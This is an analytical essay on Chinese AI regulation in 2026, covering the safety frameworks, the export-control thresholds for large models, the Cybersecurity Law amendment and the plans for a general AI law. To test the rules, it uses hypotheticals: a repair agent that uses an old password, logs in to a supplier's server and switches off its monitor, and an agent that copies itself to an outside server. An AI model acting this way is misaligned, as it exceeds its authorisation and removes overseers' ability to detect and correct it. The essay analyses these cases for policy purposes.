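In its governing principles, TC260 now proposes to "actively study" shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks and to act promptly against risks to human survival. The promise to study is modest, but putting the word "catastrophic" into an official document's principles makes it easier for a later drafter to propose a rule on the subject.

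TC260 is franker than before about open-weight models. It says that others can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that the developer can't fix every copy. It also criticizes closed models because one company designs their safeguards and outsiders find them hard to audit. Both criticisms are correct, but a company can still give auditors access to a closed model after release.

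In a fuller text reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the state television interviewer said the framework sets red lines for people who download and use open models. Wen replied that safeguards should tighten as the risk rises and loosen as it falls. Red lines for users may guide well-intentioned companies, but they won't stop someone who wants help with a pathogen.

### The repair agent under the 2026 texts

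The Interim Measures barely covered the agent that a firm uses to fix its payment system, but the 2026 texts have terms for nearly everything it does.

| What the agent does | Implementation Opinions | Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a password from an old file | Exceeds the user's authorisation (point 6) | Abuse of identity and permissions |
| Enters the supplier's server | Breaks the aim of lawful behaviour (point 7) | Attack arising from a legitimate task |
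| Changes settings there | People should be able to intercept it (point 10) | A person should approve high-risk operations |
| Switches off the monitor | Improper behaviour to detect and block (point 2) | Bypassing of safeguards |

If the firm and its vendor had followed this advice, the story would probably have ended early. The agent would have had its own account with access only to the listed machines. An engineer would have received a request to approve the login to the supplier's server and might have refused it. The monitor would have run on a separate machine that the agent couldn't reach, but if the firm's only guide was the advice to detect and block, it would have had to think of that itself.

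If the firm hadn't followed it, no regulator could punish the firm for breaching the Opinions or Framework 3.0. The supplier could still demand compensation, and the authorities might act under existing cybersecurity law. A court might also consider the two texts when deciding whether the firm had taken reasonable care, which would give them some practical force without a new rule.

If the agent instead worked for a bank, and financial regulators had used point 11 to require testing, the vendor might have to show before the sale that the agent stays within its permissions, and recall it after the incident. A recall would work for an agent that runs on the vendor's servers. If the firm had built the agent from an open-weight model and ran it on its own machines, there would be no vendor to recall it, and the firm would have to find out what went wrong and switch it off.

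## Export controls with capability thresholds, October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed numerical thresholds for AI models in Announcement No. 48. A developer whose model reaches one of them would need a licence to send its core technology abroad, but reaching a threshold would have no consequence inside China. The Interim Measures contain no threshold, and TC260's 2024 proposal for a register of AI systems above a certain level of computing power did not specify the level.

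### A draft and a duty already in force

China added algorithms to its export catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok. In July 2025 it added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets this addition as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in these technologies.

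The ministries now propose 40 additions, of which 23 concern AI, five biomedicine and 12 solar power. They would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by a Beijing law firm. The catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on importing and exporting technology. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that both are separate from China's controls on dual-use items.

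These additions are a draft, and the ministries took comments on them until 15 November. The two law firms posted their guides on 17 and 20 November, and neither firm reports that the ministries have adopted the draft. But both guides describe the situation in October, so they would not cover a decision made just after the consultation closed.

The announcement also contains a duty that applied at once. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the export with the commerce ministry, even if the export had already begun. 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) gives four situations that require registration:

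- transferring ownership of the technology abroad;
- licensing technology in China for use abroad;
- a change that puts the technology's owner or actual controller outside China;
- anything else the commerce ministry specifies.

The third would cover deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a review.

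Exporters register the parties, the destination, the technology, its use and the expected price. They decide for themselves whether a technology is on the list. An official might notice an alarming customer or use, but the registration doesn't include any safety test results. ChinaTalk (2026) found no interim registration duty in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks the government wants better data before it decides what to license.

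Registration doesn't seem to have delayed companies much. On 22 October, six days after the duty began, a state media account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, as the technology site IT之家 reported in *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The report doesn't name the models. By ChinaTalk's count, DeepSeek had released no model above the proposed size limit, so it may have registered because of a model's ranking, because of a larger new model, or as a precaution.

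### Three thresholds and a separate rule on data

A licence would be necessary for the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on some measure of performance or use.

Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for making training or operation more efficient. A company could therefore need a licence to send its training code to a foreign partner, even if it kept the finished weights at home.

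Reports differ on whether the model must also have been trained on "important data". Chinese regulators use this term for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The Bloomberg report in The Straits Times describes curbs on models that both were trained on such data and have at least 2 trillion parameters. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat these as separate grounds for control, as do the press reports that Shivam (2026) summarises in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

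The law firms' reading is much better supported. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, working from the draft's annex, describe two exceptions that apply only to the important-data ground. One covers data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The other covers models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, if the developer also takes security measures, the outputs don't reproduce the data, and the data haven't substantially improved core research and development in the field concerned. A model that qualifies for an exception can still need a licence because of its size. Size alone can therefore be enough, and a 3-trillion-parameter model trained entirely on public web pages would be restricted. A small model trained on confidential surveys of the power grid might also be restricted, because of the important data. Models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, could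 not be exported at all.

The ranking test is the vaguest of the three. The draft refers to public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms, but ChinaTalk notes that the draft doesn't name any, and rankings often differ. The criteria include overall performance, specialised abilities, global call volume (how often people use the model), training efficiency and safety. A cheap, popular model of modest ability might therefore qualify. So might a model ranked among the world's ten safest, even though the test is meant to find dangerous models.

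### The computing test worked through

A common approximation for the computing power used in training is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, two when the model processes the token and four when the training program works out how to adjust the model. The formula leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning, which can add a good deal of computation.

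Training a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or 12% of the threshold. But the model would still need a licence if it had more than 2 trillion parameters in total.

A design called mixture of experts makes this possible. The developer divides much of the model into many parts, the "experts", and the model activates only a few of them for each token. RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* (2026) describes one example, TeleChat3-105B-A4.7B. The name shows that the model has 105 billion parameters in total, of which 4.7 billion are active at a time. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B appears to follow the same convention, with 2.4 trillion in total and 95 billion active.

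The table applies the formula to both kinds of parameter count. The 20 trillion tokens for the Qwen model are an assumption, and the last model is invented.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | Operations, from active parameters | Operations, from total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above, with 2 trillion in total | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
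| TeleChat3-105B-A4.7B | 4.7 billion | 105 billion | 15 trillion | 4.2 × 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 95 billion | 2.4 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| Model that always uses every parameter | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 10 trillion | 9 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |

Arithmetically, only the active parameters belong in the formula, because the inactive ones are not used to process a given token. On that count, Alibaba would have to train the Qwen model on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. If all parameters were counted, 7 trillion tokens would be enough, but most of the counted operations would never have taken place.

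The main disagreement is over whether training operations or total parameters better indicate what a model can do. ChinaTalk argues that training operations make mixture-of-experts models look weaker than they are. Chinese developers, who are short of computing power, rely on this design, so ChinaTalk considers total parameters a much better guide to the Chinese frontier. Figures from the research group Epoch AI support this. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached 10^26 operations, and the highest estimates were about 2 × 10^25. But four models had passed 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The parameter threshold therefore currently restricts some of the best released Chinese models, while the computing threshold restricts none.

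Total size is also a flawed test, because developers choose it freely and could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters to stay under the limit. It also doesn't reflect how intensively a developer trained the model. The last model in the table takes more than seven times as much computing power to train as the first, but it falls below both thresholds and would need a licence only if it ranked in a top ten. Counting only active parameters wouldn't help, since the Qwen model's 95 billion are less than 5% of the limit.

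Meeting any one of the tests is enough to trigger the controls, so each test partly covers the others' gaps. The parameter limit is also fixed, while models are growing. In September Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so a size that was unusual in October 2026 may soon be common.

### Open weights and foreign customers

In answers to journalists that IT之家 reprinted in full, the commerce ministry said the main question is whether restricted technology leaves China. The same model can therefore be treated very differently.

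| What the developer does with a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Uses it internally or supplies it only within China | No export, so no licence |
| Sells access abroad through an interface, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Publishes the weights | Licence, possibly automatic |
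| Gives the weights to a foreign customer | Licence |
| Shares weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The exemption for online services makes sense for both security and commerce, because foreign customers get the model's answers but not its weights. It also means that the export rules don't apply when a user abroad asks a Chinese chatbot about his failing bacterial cultures. The exemption for lightweight versions is harder to apply, because the ministry hasn't defined how small a version must be to qualify.

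The ministry says an automatic licence lets an export go ahead more or less as soon as the company reports it. The ministry wants to support an open-source ecosystem, and publishing a model's weights would qualify for an automatic licence. A developer would need an ordinary licence to give its weights to one bank in Singapore, but might need only an automatic one to publish them for everyone.

This is backwards if the aim is to prevent misuse. The ministry can check who the bank is and what it wants the model for, and the bank can promise to protect the weights. Publication makes the model available to people nobody has checked, and it can't be undone. ChinaTalk observes that the exemption for technology that is already public also gives developers a reason to release large models before the rules become final.

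Akin describes the automatic licence as available only for restricted AI technologies, so a developer couldn't use it to publish a prohibited tool. The ministry would know about the release of a restricted model beforehand, but whether it could stop the release depends on procedures it hasn't published. Foreign companies that build on Chinese models worry instead that future weights might arrive late or not at all. Shivam mentions Indian businesses that use DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, and the early registrations will have reassured them somewhat.

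### Preventing misuse or protecting an advantage

The ministry presents the AI additions mainly as a safety measure. According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, it argues that AI capable of writing and modifying malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems, and could threaten humanity's shared security in the hands of "non-state actors or malicious entities". The ministry also says it wants AI to stay under human control.

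Some of the additions fit this explanation well. The draft would ban exports of AI-driven technology for generating malicious code that evades detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and could attack such systems. Tools that help find software vulnerabilities, which defenders need as much as attackers do, would require a licence. In the biomedical part, the ministries propose to ban exports of techniques for genetically modifying pathogens to give them new functions. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the exceptions for other biomedical platforms and products don't apply to these techniques. This is the closest the announcement comes to biological weapons, but it covers laboratory techniques, and Akin's list of the AI additions doesn't include models that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

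The thresholds for large models fit the explanation less well. The ministry says it will remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced. That makes sense for protecting a commercial lead, but a model that can help with a cyberattack can still do so after a better one appears. The neighbouring entries on chip design, memory and large computing clusters also look like technologies China wants to keep to itself. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors, quoted in The Straits Times, points out that China has a growing edge in AI, solar power and biotechnology.

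The most advanced models are usually also the most dangerous, so a test for advanced models roughly identifies the dangerous ones. The American government has used similar reasoning. This is a partial defense of the safety reading, but it doesn't explain why publishing the weights should be easier than selling them to a known customer.

Easy publication is also a problem for the other reading, since giving technology away does little to protect it, but there is a fairly good answer. Chinese developers that publish weights generally keep their training data and code private, and the draft would restrict some of that know-how. Free weights have also brought these developers users and recognition abroad. A government could reasonably want to keep the know-how at home while letting the finished models spread.

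ChinaTalk sorts the proposals along these lines, treating those on frontier models, chips and clusters as mainly about intellectual property and those on training data and cyber capabilities as mainly about state security. It quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping called the protection of intellectual property a matter of national security, so officials may not see the two purposes as competing. Judged by what the draft would restrict, the bans on malicious code and pathogen techniques are credible safety measures, while the model thresholds mostly protect technology.

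The concern about human control has even less support. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the entries on agents measure how deeply an agent can carry out a task, how accurate and successful it is, and how well it can operate other systems. These measures indicate how useful an agent is, and perhaps how much damage it could do, but not whether it stays within its permissions or lets people switch it off. The repair agent that disables its monitor would not score lower for doing so, and might score higher for finishing the job.

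### The same model inside China

The company whose unreleased model finds unknown flaws in software and combines them into working attacks would probably need a licence to sell the weights to a foreign customer, because of either the model's size or its skill at finding vulnerabilities. But the announcement wouldn't require the company to test the model, restrict who used it or tell the ministry if it kept the model in Shanghai and gave a thousand employees access, or if it sold the model to another company in China.

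Officials might refuse an export licence until the developer submitted tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. But a refusal would only stop the export. The developer could still use the model in China with the same flaws, and a developer that never applied for a licence would not face this requirement. The red lines that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia drew up are voluntary, but they apply before release and can lead a company to stop development.

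Governments can also use a size threshold to impose duties on domestic developers. The figure of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of models above it to report their training and safety test results to the government. The order is no longer in force, but California uses the same figure in SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The American government also used it for export controls on model weights in January 2025, but withdrew those controls that May.

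The Chinese ministries use capability thresholds only to control exports, partly because the catalogue rests on trade law, which gives the commerce ministry powers over exports. A requirement to test models that stay in China would need a basis in another law.

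## The Cybersecurity Law and plans for a general AI law

The Cybersecurity Law is the first place to look for a duty to test or secure models that stay in China, because it ranks above any ministry's rule and has included an article on AI since 1 January 2026. Another possible source is a general AI law, which the government has promised in varying terms since 2023.

### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

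The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, adopted the article on 28 October 2025 as part of a wider amendment. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) describes the result as a framework for the safety and development of AI. According to AI Safety in China, the new Article 20 commits the government to:

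- supporting AI research and the supply of data and computing power;
- improving ethics guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight;
- promoting new ways of managing cybersecurity, including with AI.

Article 20 assigns all of this work to the state. It is in the law's second chapter, on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, which sets out the state's general role. Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter, therefore sees the article as a policy signal that creates no binding duty for developers. A company that trained a model capable of writing malware and never tested it would not breach Article 20. The article also doesn't mention AI-driven cyberattacks, which is odd for a cybersecurity law.

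Concordia's reading is persuasive, but the article could still matter indirectly. A CAC official drafting a rule on dangerous capabilities needs a basis in higher law, and could now cite the passage on risk assessment and oversight. A company might object that telling the state to strengthen its oversight doesn't authorise the CAC to impose new obligations on developers. A clause that said what developers must do would give the rule a much stronger legal basis.

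The rest of the amendment has more force. In Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025), a spokesman for the legislature says the amendment refines the provisions on legal liability, and the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025) reports tougher penalties for cybersecurity breaches. A developer whose poor server security let a thief steal a model's weights might therefore face a heavier penalty than before. But these penalties are for failures of network security, so the company in the second test case, whose unreleased model builds attacks from software flaws, could avoid them by securing its network, even if it never examined the model.

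### How the emergency guide grades an incident

TC260's guidelines on responding to AI incidents, released in September 2025, are more practical than Article 20. Under the guidelines, a company grades an incident as especially major, major, significant or general, based on the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the harm to society.

Besides response teams and reports to regulators, *AI Safety in China* describes steps to take before, during and after an incident. A company keeps a library of tests up to date and monitors the model's inputs, outputs and parameters as well as system traffic, with automatic alerts. It may retrain the model to contain an incident, and afterwards it audits what happened and revises its plans. Most of these steps follow China's existing standards for cybersecurity incidents, so many companies will already have the staff and practices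 for them.

The guidelines are for companies that provide AI services, so the company with the unreleased model is outside their main audience. The repair agent that logs in to a supplier's server doesn't fit the guidelines' category of cyberattacks well, because the examples, tampering with a model and overloading a service, are attacks on an AI system rather than intrusions by one.

Grading by damage also works badly for near misses. Suppose an AI agent copied itself to an outside server, and an engineer found and deleted the copy an hour later. If no important service stopped, the company lost almost nothing and the public never noticed, the incident would probably get the lowest level. Yet a regulator worried about loss of control would want to know about it more than about many larger data leaks. The guidelines barely mention frontier risks, and they can't require a company to report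 anything that other rules don't already cover.

### The general AI law from 2023 to 2026

In its 2023 and 2024 annual legislative plans, the State Council said it was preparing a draft "AI Law" for the NPC Standing Committee. The name then disappeared from the plans for a time.

| Date | Source of the wording | What it promised |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | State Council plans | A draft "AI Law" for submission to the legislature |
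| May 2025 | State Council plan | Legislative work for the healthy development of AI |
| May 2025 | NPC plan | "Legislative projects" on the same subject |
| 2026 | State Council plan | Faster comprehensive AI legislation |
| 27 May 2026 | Vice justice minister | Faster research on comprehensive legislation, and progress towards it |
| 31 July 2026 | Planning commission spokesman | A faster legislative process for the "AI Law" |

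The change in 2025 looks like a retreat, but Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led one of the scholars' drafts, argued in two newspaper essays that the approach was evolving, not stalling. According to AI Safety in China's summary of her view, the legislature would first add AI provisions to laws it was already revising, such as the Road Traffic Safety Law for assisted driving. Agencies would add small, targeted regulations, and a comprehensive law would come eventually.

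Events since then mostly fit her account. The Cybersecurity Law got its AI article that October, and a legislative official listed the Road Traffic Safety Law among the laws to be revised in 2026. But her account would also be consistent with the government having quietly given up on a general law, at least until the promises became firmer in 2026.

In March 2026 China's Five-Year Plan included AI safety for the first time, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* reports that the cabinet plans to accelerate comprehensive legislation. On 17 July Xi Jinping called for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, Xinhua reported. Two weeks later the planning commission's spokesman, Jiang Yi, used the name "AI Law" again, according to IT之家.

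The English reports make the May promise sound more advanced than it was. Xinhua's *China to refine AI-related legal framework* (2026) says that work on comprehensive AI legislation will be "accelerated". The Chinese wording, reported by the news site Huanqiu (2026), is *jiākuài yánjiū tuījìn*, which promises to speed up *research on* the legislation as well as to advance it. The vice minister, Wu Zeng, mentioned the legislation under scientific and technological innovation, beside a law on the "low-altitude economy" of drones and similar aircraft. A law that begins as innovation policy can still contain safety duties, but the promise does not guarantee them.

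The legislature's schedule gives little reason to expect an AI law soon. At the same press conference, Huang Wei of its legal affairs commission listed bills for 2026 on farmland, finance, childcare and many other subjects. Xinhua's Chinese report gives only part of the list, and that part includes no AI law. The legislature had finished 58 of the 79 top-priority projects planned for its five-year term, and in 2027 it will start work on its successor's plan. The term ends in March 2028, so an AI law that isn't well advanced by then will probably need a place in the next plan.

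### The scholars' drafts

Two groups of scholars wrote model laws after the State Council's announcement in 2023. Zhou Hui led the drafting of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) model law, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) provides in English. Zhang Linghan's group followed with a "scholars' draft" in 2024. Neither has official standing.

The CASS model law would put high-risk AI products and services on a "negative list" and require a permit for them. The scholars' draft would instead place heavier duties on "critical AI", which includes foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use. A permit requirement lets the authorities refuse a product in advance, but only if it is already on the list. The "critical AI" category could cover a powerful general model without anyone predicting its uses, but it would need a numerical threshold.

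Other articles of the scholars' draft are much broader. In CSET's translation, Article 9 requires developers and providers to assess and explain the safety risks of their products and services, and to set up human supervision and audits. Article 7, in ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, makes developers legally liable for their development activities. The Interim Measures impose no such duty to assess risks on a developer that offers no public service. Under the draft, the second company would have a harder time arguing that its model was exempt from outside oversight, although it could still say that an internal model isn't yet a "product". Article 9 also refers to supervision and audits "in accordance with law", so other rules would have to supply the details.

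Zhou made the clearest proposal on catastrophic risk later, in an essay published in late 2025. AI Safety in China reports that he wants legislation to cover AI from design and training through deployment to retirement. He would then add a legal "safety valve" allowing the State Council to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of a specific high-risk technology. He was responding to warnings that superintelligent systems might threaten human survival, and he insisted on strict conditions to prevent abuse of the power.

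No existing Chinese instrument on AI explicitly gives the State Council, China's cabinet, the power to suspend a model's training. Such a power would need to come with a duty to test and report, because the State Council can't suspend a training run it doesn't know about, or judge whether the conditions for suspension are met without tests of the model. The duty would have more effect from day to day than the suspension power.

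Both lead drafters also co-wrote the *Science* article that suggested more caution about frontier models. They urged Chinese developers to be more transparent about their safety measures for such models and to back those measures with evidence.

Open-weight models are a harder problem for the drafters. In a May 2025 essay, Zhang Linghan and her colleague He Jiaxin defended exemptions for open-source developers, including one from algorithm registration, but on strict conditions. The developer would have to be non-profit, publish more than the weights, issue a risk assessment and take measures against misuse. Any income from the model might disqualify the developer, so companies that sell access to their open models might not benefit. AI Safety in China doubts that developers could meet all the conditions, particularly those on monitoring use and patching flaws.

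AI Safety in China covered renewed discussion of expert drafts in its brief of 15 October 2026. Zhou had acknowledged a year earlier that Chinese legal scholars disagreed on whether the country needed a comprehensive law yet.

### The planning commission's statement of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the planning commission's department for innovation and high technology, gave the most detailed official account so far of what AI legislation might cover. The fullest report is Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, on a Vietnamese news site. Wang said that the commission was speeding up legislation to govern how companies develop and use AI over a model's whole life cycle. The plans have several parts:

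- legislation to support data, computing power and algorithms;
- management of important uses of AI;
- safety standards and ethics guidelines for the whole life cycle;
- regular reviews, with changes to provisions that no longer work;
- transition periods, guidance for companies, and regulatory sandboxes for particular sectors.

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test a product under relaxed rules while officials watch. It is unrelated to the sealed test environments that some models have broken out of.

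Wang also said that developers and operators must manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. This would be a considerable change if it became law, because Chinese developers publish few safety results. A sensible rule on vulnerabilities would have to separate what a company tells a ministry immediately from what it tells the public later, after others have had time to fix their software.

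Life-cycle standards could cover models before release, because the life cycle includes development. But TC260 has recommended protection throughout the life cycle since 2024 without obliging anyone to provide it. The effect of the new standards will depend on whether they are mandatory and whether they include tests for dangerous capabilities, and Wang's reported remarks settle neither point. The legislation on data, computing power and algorithms is also meant to support all three, so it may well speed up data-centre construction without creating a duty to report large training runs.

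Foreign reports link the plan to fears of losing control of AI. The Korean broadcaster SBS interprets it as a response to those fears, and cites Bloomberg's view that Beijing is weighing the dangers of loss of control and cyberattacks. These are the reporters' explanations, and neither SBS nor Báo Mới quotes Wang on loss of control. IT之家's Chinese report on the briefing focuses on lost jobs, deepfakes, privacy and emotional dependence on AI. A law limited to those subjects could still fit much of what Wang announced.

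The next text was published on 26 November, when the National Data Administration, which the planning commission oversees, released draft opinions on data rules for AI. According to 經濟通, AI companies should take reasonable and necessary measures against content that endangers national security or harms the public interest, and should have emergency procedures and a complaints channel. A company that has followed the law and taken such measures could cite this to reduce or escape liability. This is still a rule about content, but it would take a company's precautions into account, whereas the Interim Measures' ban on prohibited content makes no exception for a careful provider. The comment period ran until 6 December, according to *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026), a note from the intellectual property firm Kangxin.

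By early December the various plans had reached very different stages.

| Measure | Stage | Date for binding duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | In force | None; it creates no duty for developers |
| Data rules for AI | Official draft, out for comment | None |
| Mandatory standard on agent safety | In drafting | None |
| General AI law | Promised; the published drafts are by scholars | None |
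| Life-cycle safety standards | Promised | None |
| Disclosure of risks, incidents and vulnerabilities | Urged by an official | None |
| Sector sandboxes | Promised | Not applicable; they relax rules |

Wang also called on other countries to share information about vulnerabilities and respond to risks together. China and the United States had already agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* says the dialogue would end a two-year freeze. In September Xi and Trump agreed in Washington on a channel for discussing AI's risks and benefits and communicating about incidents, according to SBS. Both steps are agreements between governments and place no duty on developers. A Chinese company has to tell Beijing about an escaped agent only if a Chinese rule requires it, and if the company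 doesn't report it, Chinese officials will have nothing to pass on. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support yields only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up.

### Whether to wait

The usual Chinese argument for delaying a general AI law is practical. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation*, a newsletter article from July 2026, argues that AI carries very different risks in different industries, so a general law may be too vague to help with any of them. The article proposes starting with rules for particular sectors, letting courts, local governments and pilot schemes gather experience, and passing a comprehensive law when conditions are right. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, says in People's Daily's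 *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* that perfect rules for a young technology are unrealistic and could stifle it.

Standards are easier to change than statutes, and China produces many of them. It had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026, according to an industry vice minister cited in Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). TC260 has also revised its safety framework every year. A law passed in 2023 might have contained no useful provisions on agents, and a fixed limit on model size could be out of date before the legislature amended it.

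This is a good argument against writing technical numbers into a statute, but a statute doesn't need them. The legislature could require developers of the most capable models to test for named dangers and report the results. It could let a ministry set the threshold and the test methods, and update both as often as TC260 updates its framework.

Learning from experience also suits some risks better than others. Courts can learn from many disputes over copyright or biased hiring software because each mistake is limited and correctable, but this is a bad way to learn about engineered pathogens. Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, made a related criticism of Chinese policy as a whole, arguing that lenient regulation may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage but that rules which lag behind the technology could lead to accidents and even disasters.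 Zhou also rejects the idea of developing first and regulating later.

The case for a statute is strongest on coverage and penalties. The Interim Measures exempt research and internal use, and they set no fines of their own. The frameworks cover research and internal use but are not binding. A statute could extend legal duties to unreleased models, punish developers that conceal dangerous test results, and decide which ministry is in charge. It could also settle who is liable when an AI agent acts on its own. At an internet conference on 4 November, Yu Jihong, the president of Beijing Normal University, listed agent liability among the gaps to fill quickly, according to Guangming Online's *法治护航智能向善 全球共绘AI治理新图景* (2026).

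A statute could also make matters worse. If the drafters of a law on AI's "healthy development" copied the Interim Measures' exemption for research and internal use, the exemption would outrank any ministry's rule, and the CAC could no longer narrow it. Developers and the ministries that promote AI would have good reason to ask for this. For addressing catastrophic risk, the law's article on scope therefore matters more than how soon it passes.

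The State Council could act sooner by issuing an administrative regulation without waiting for the legislature. Ministries could then base more detailed rules on it. A short regulation on testing, reporting and securing the most capable models would fill the largest gaps in the Interim Measures, and the general law could follow. None of the plans announced in 2026 includes such a regulation.
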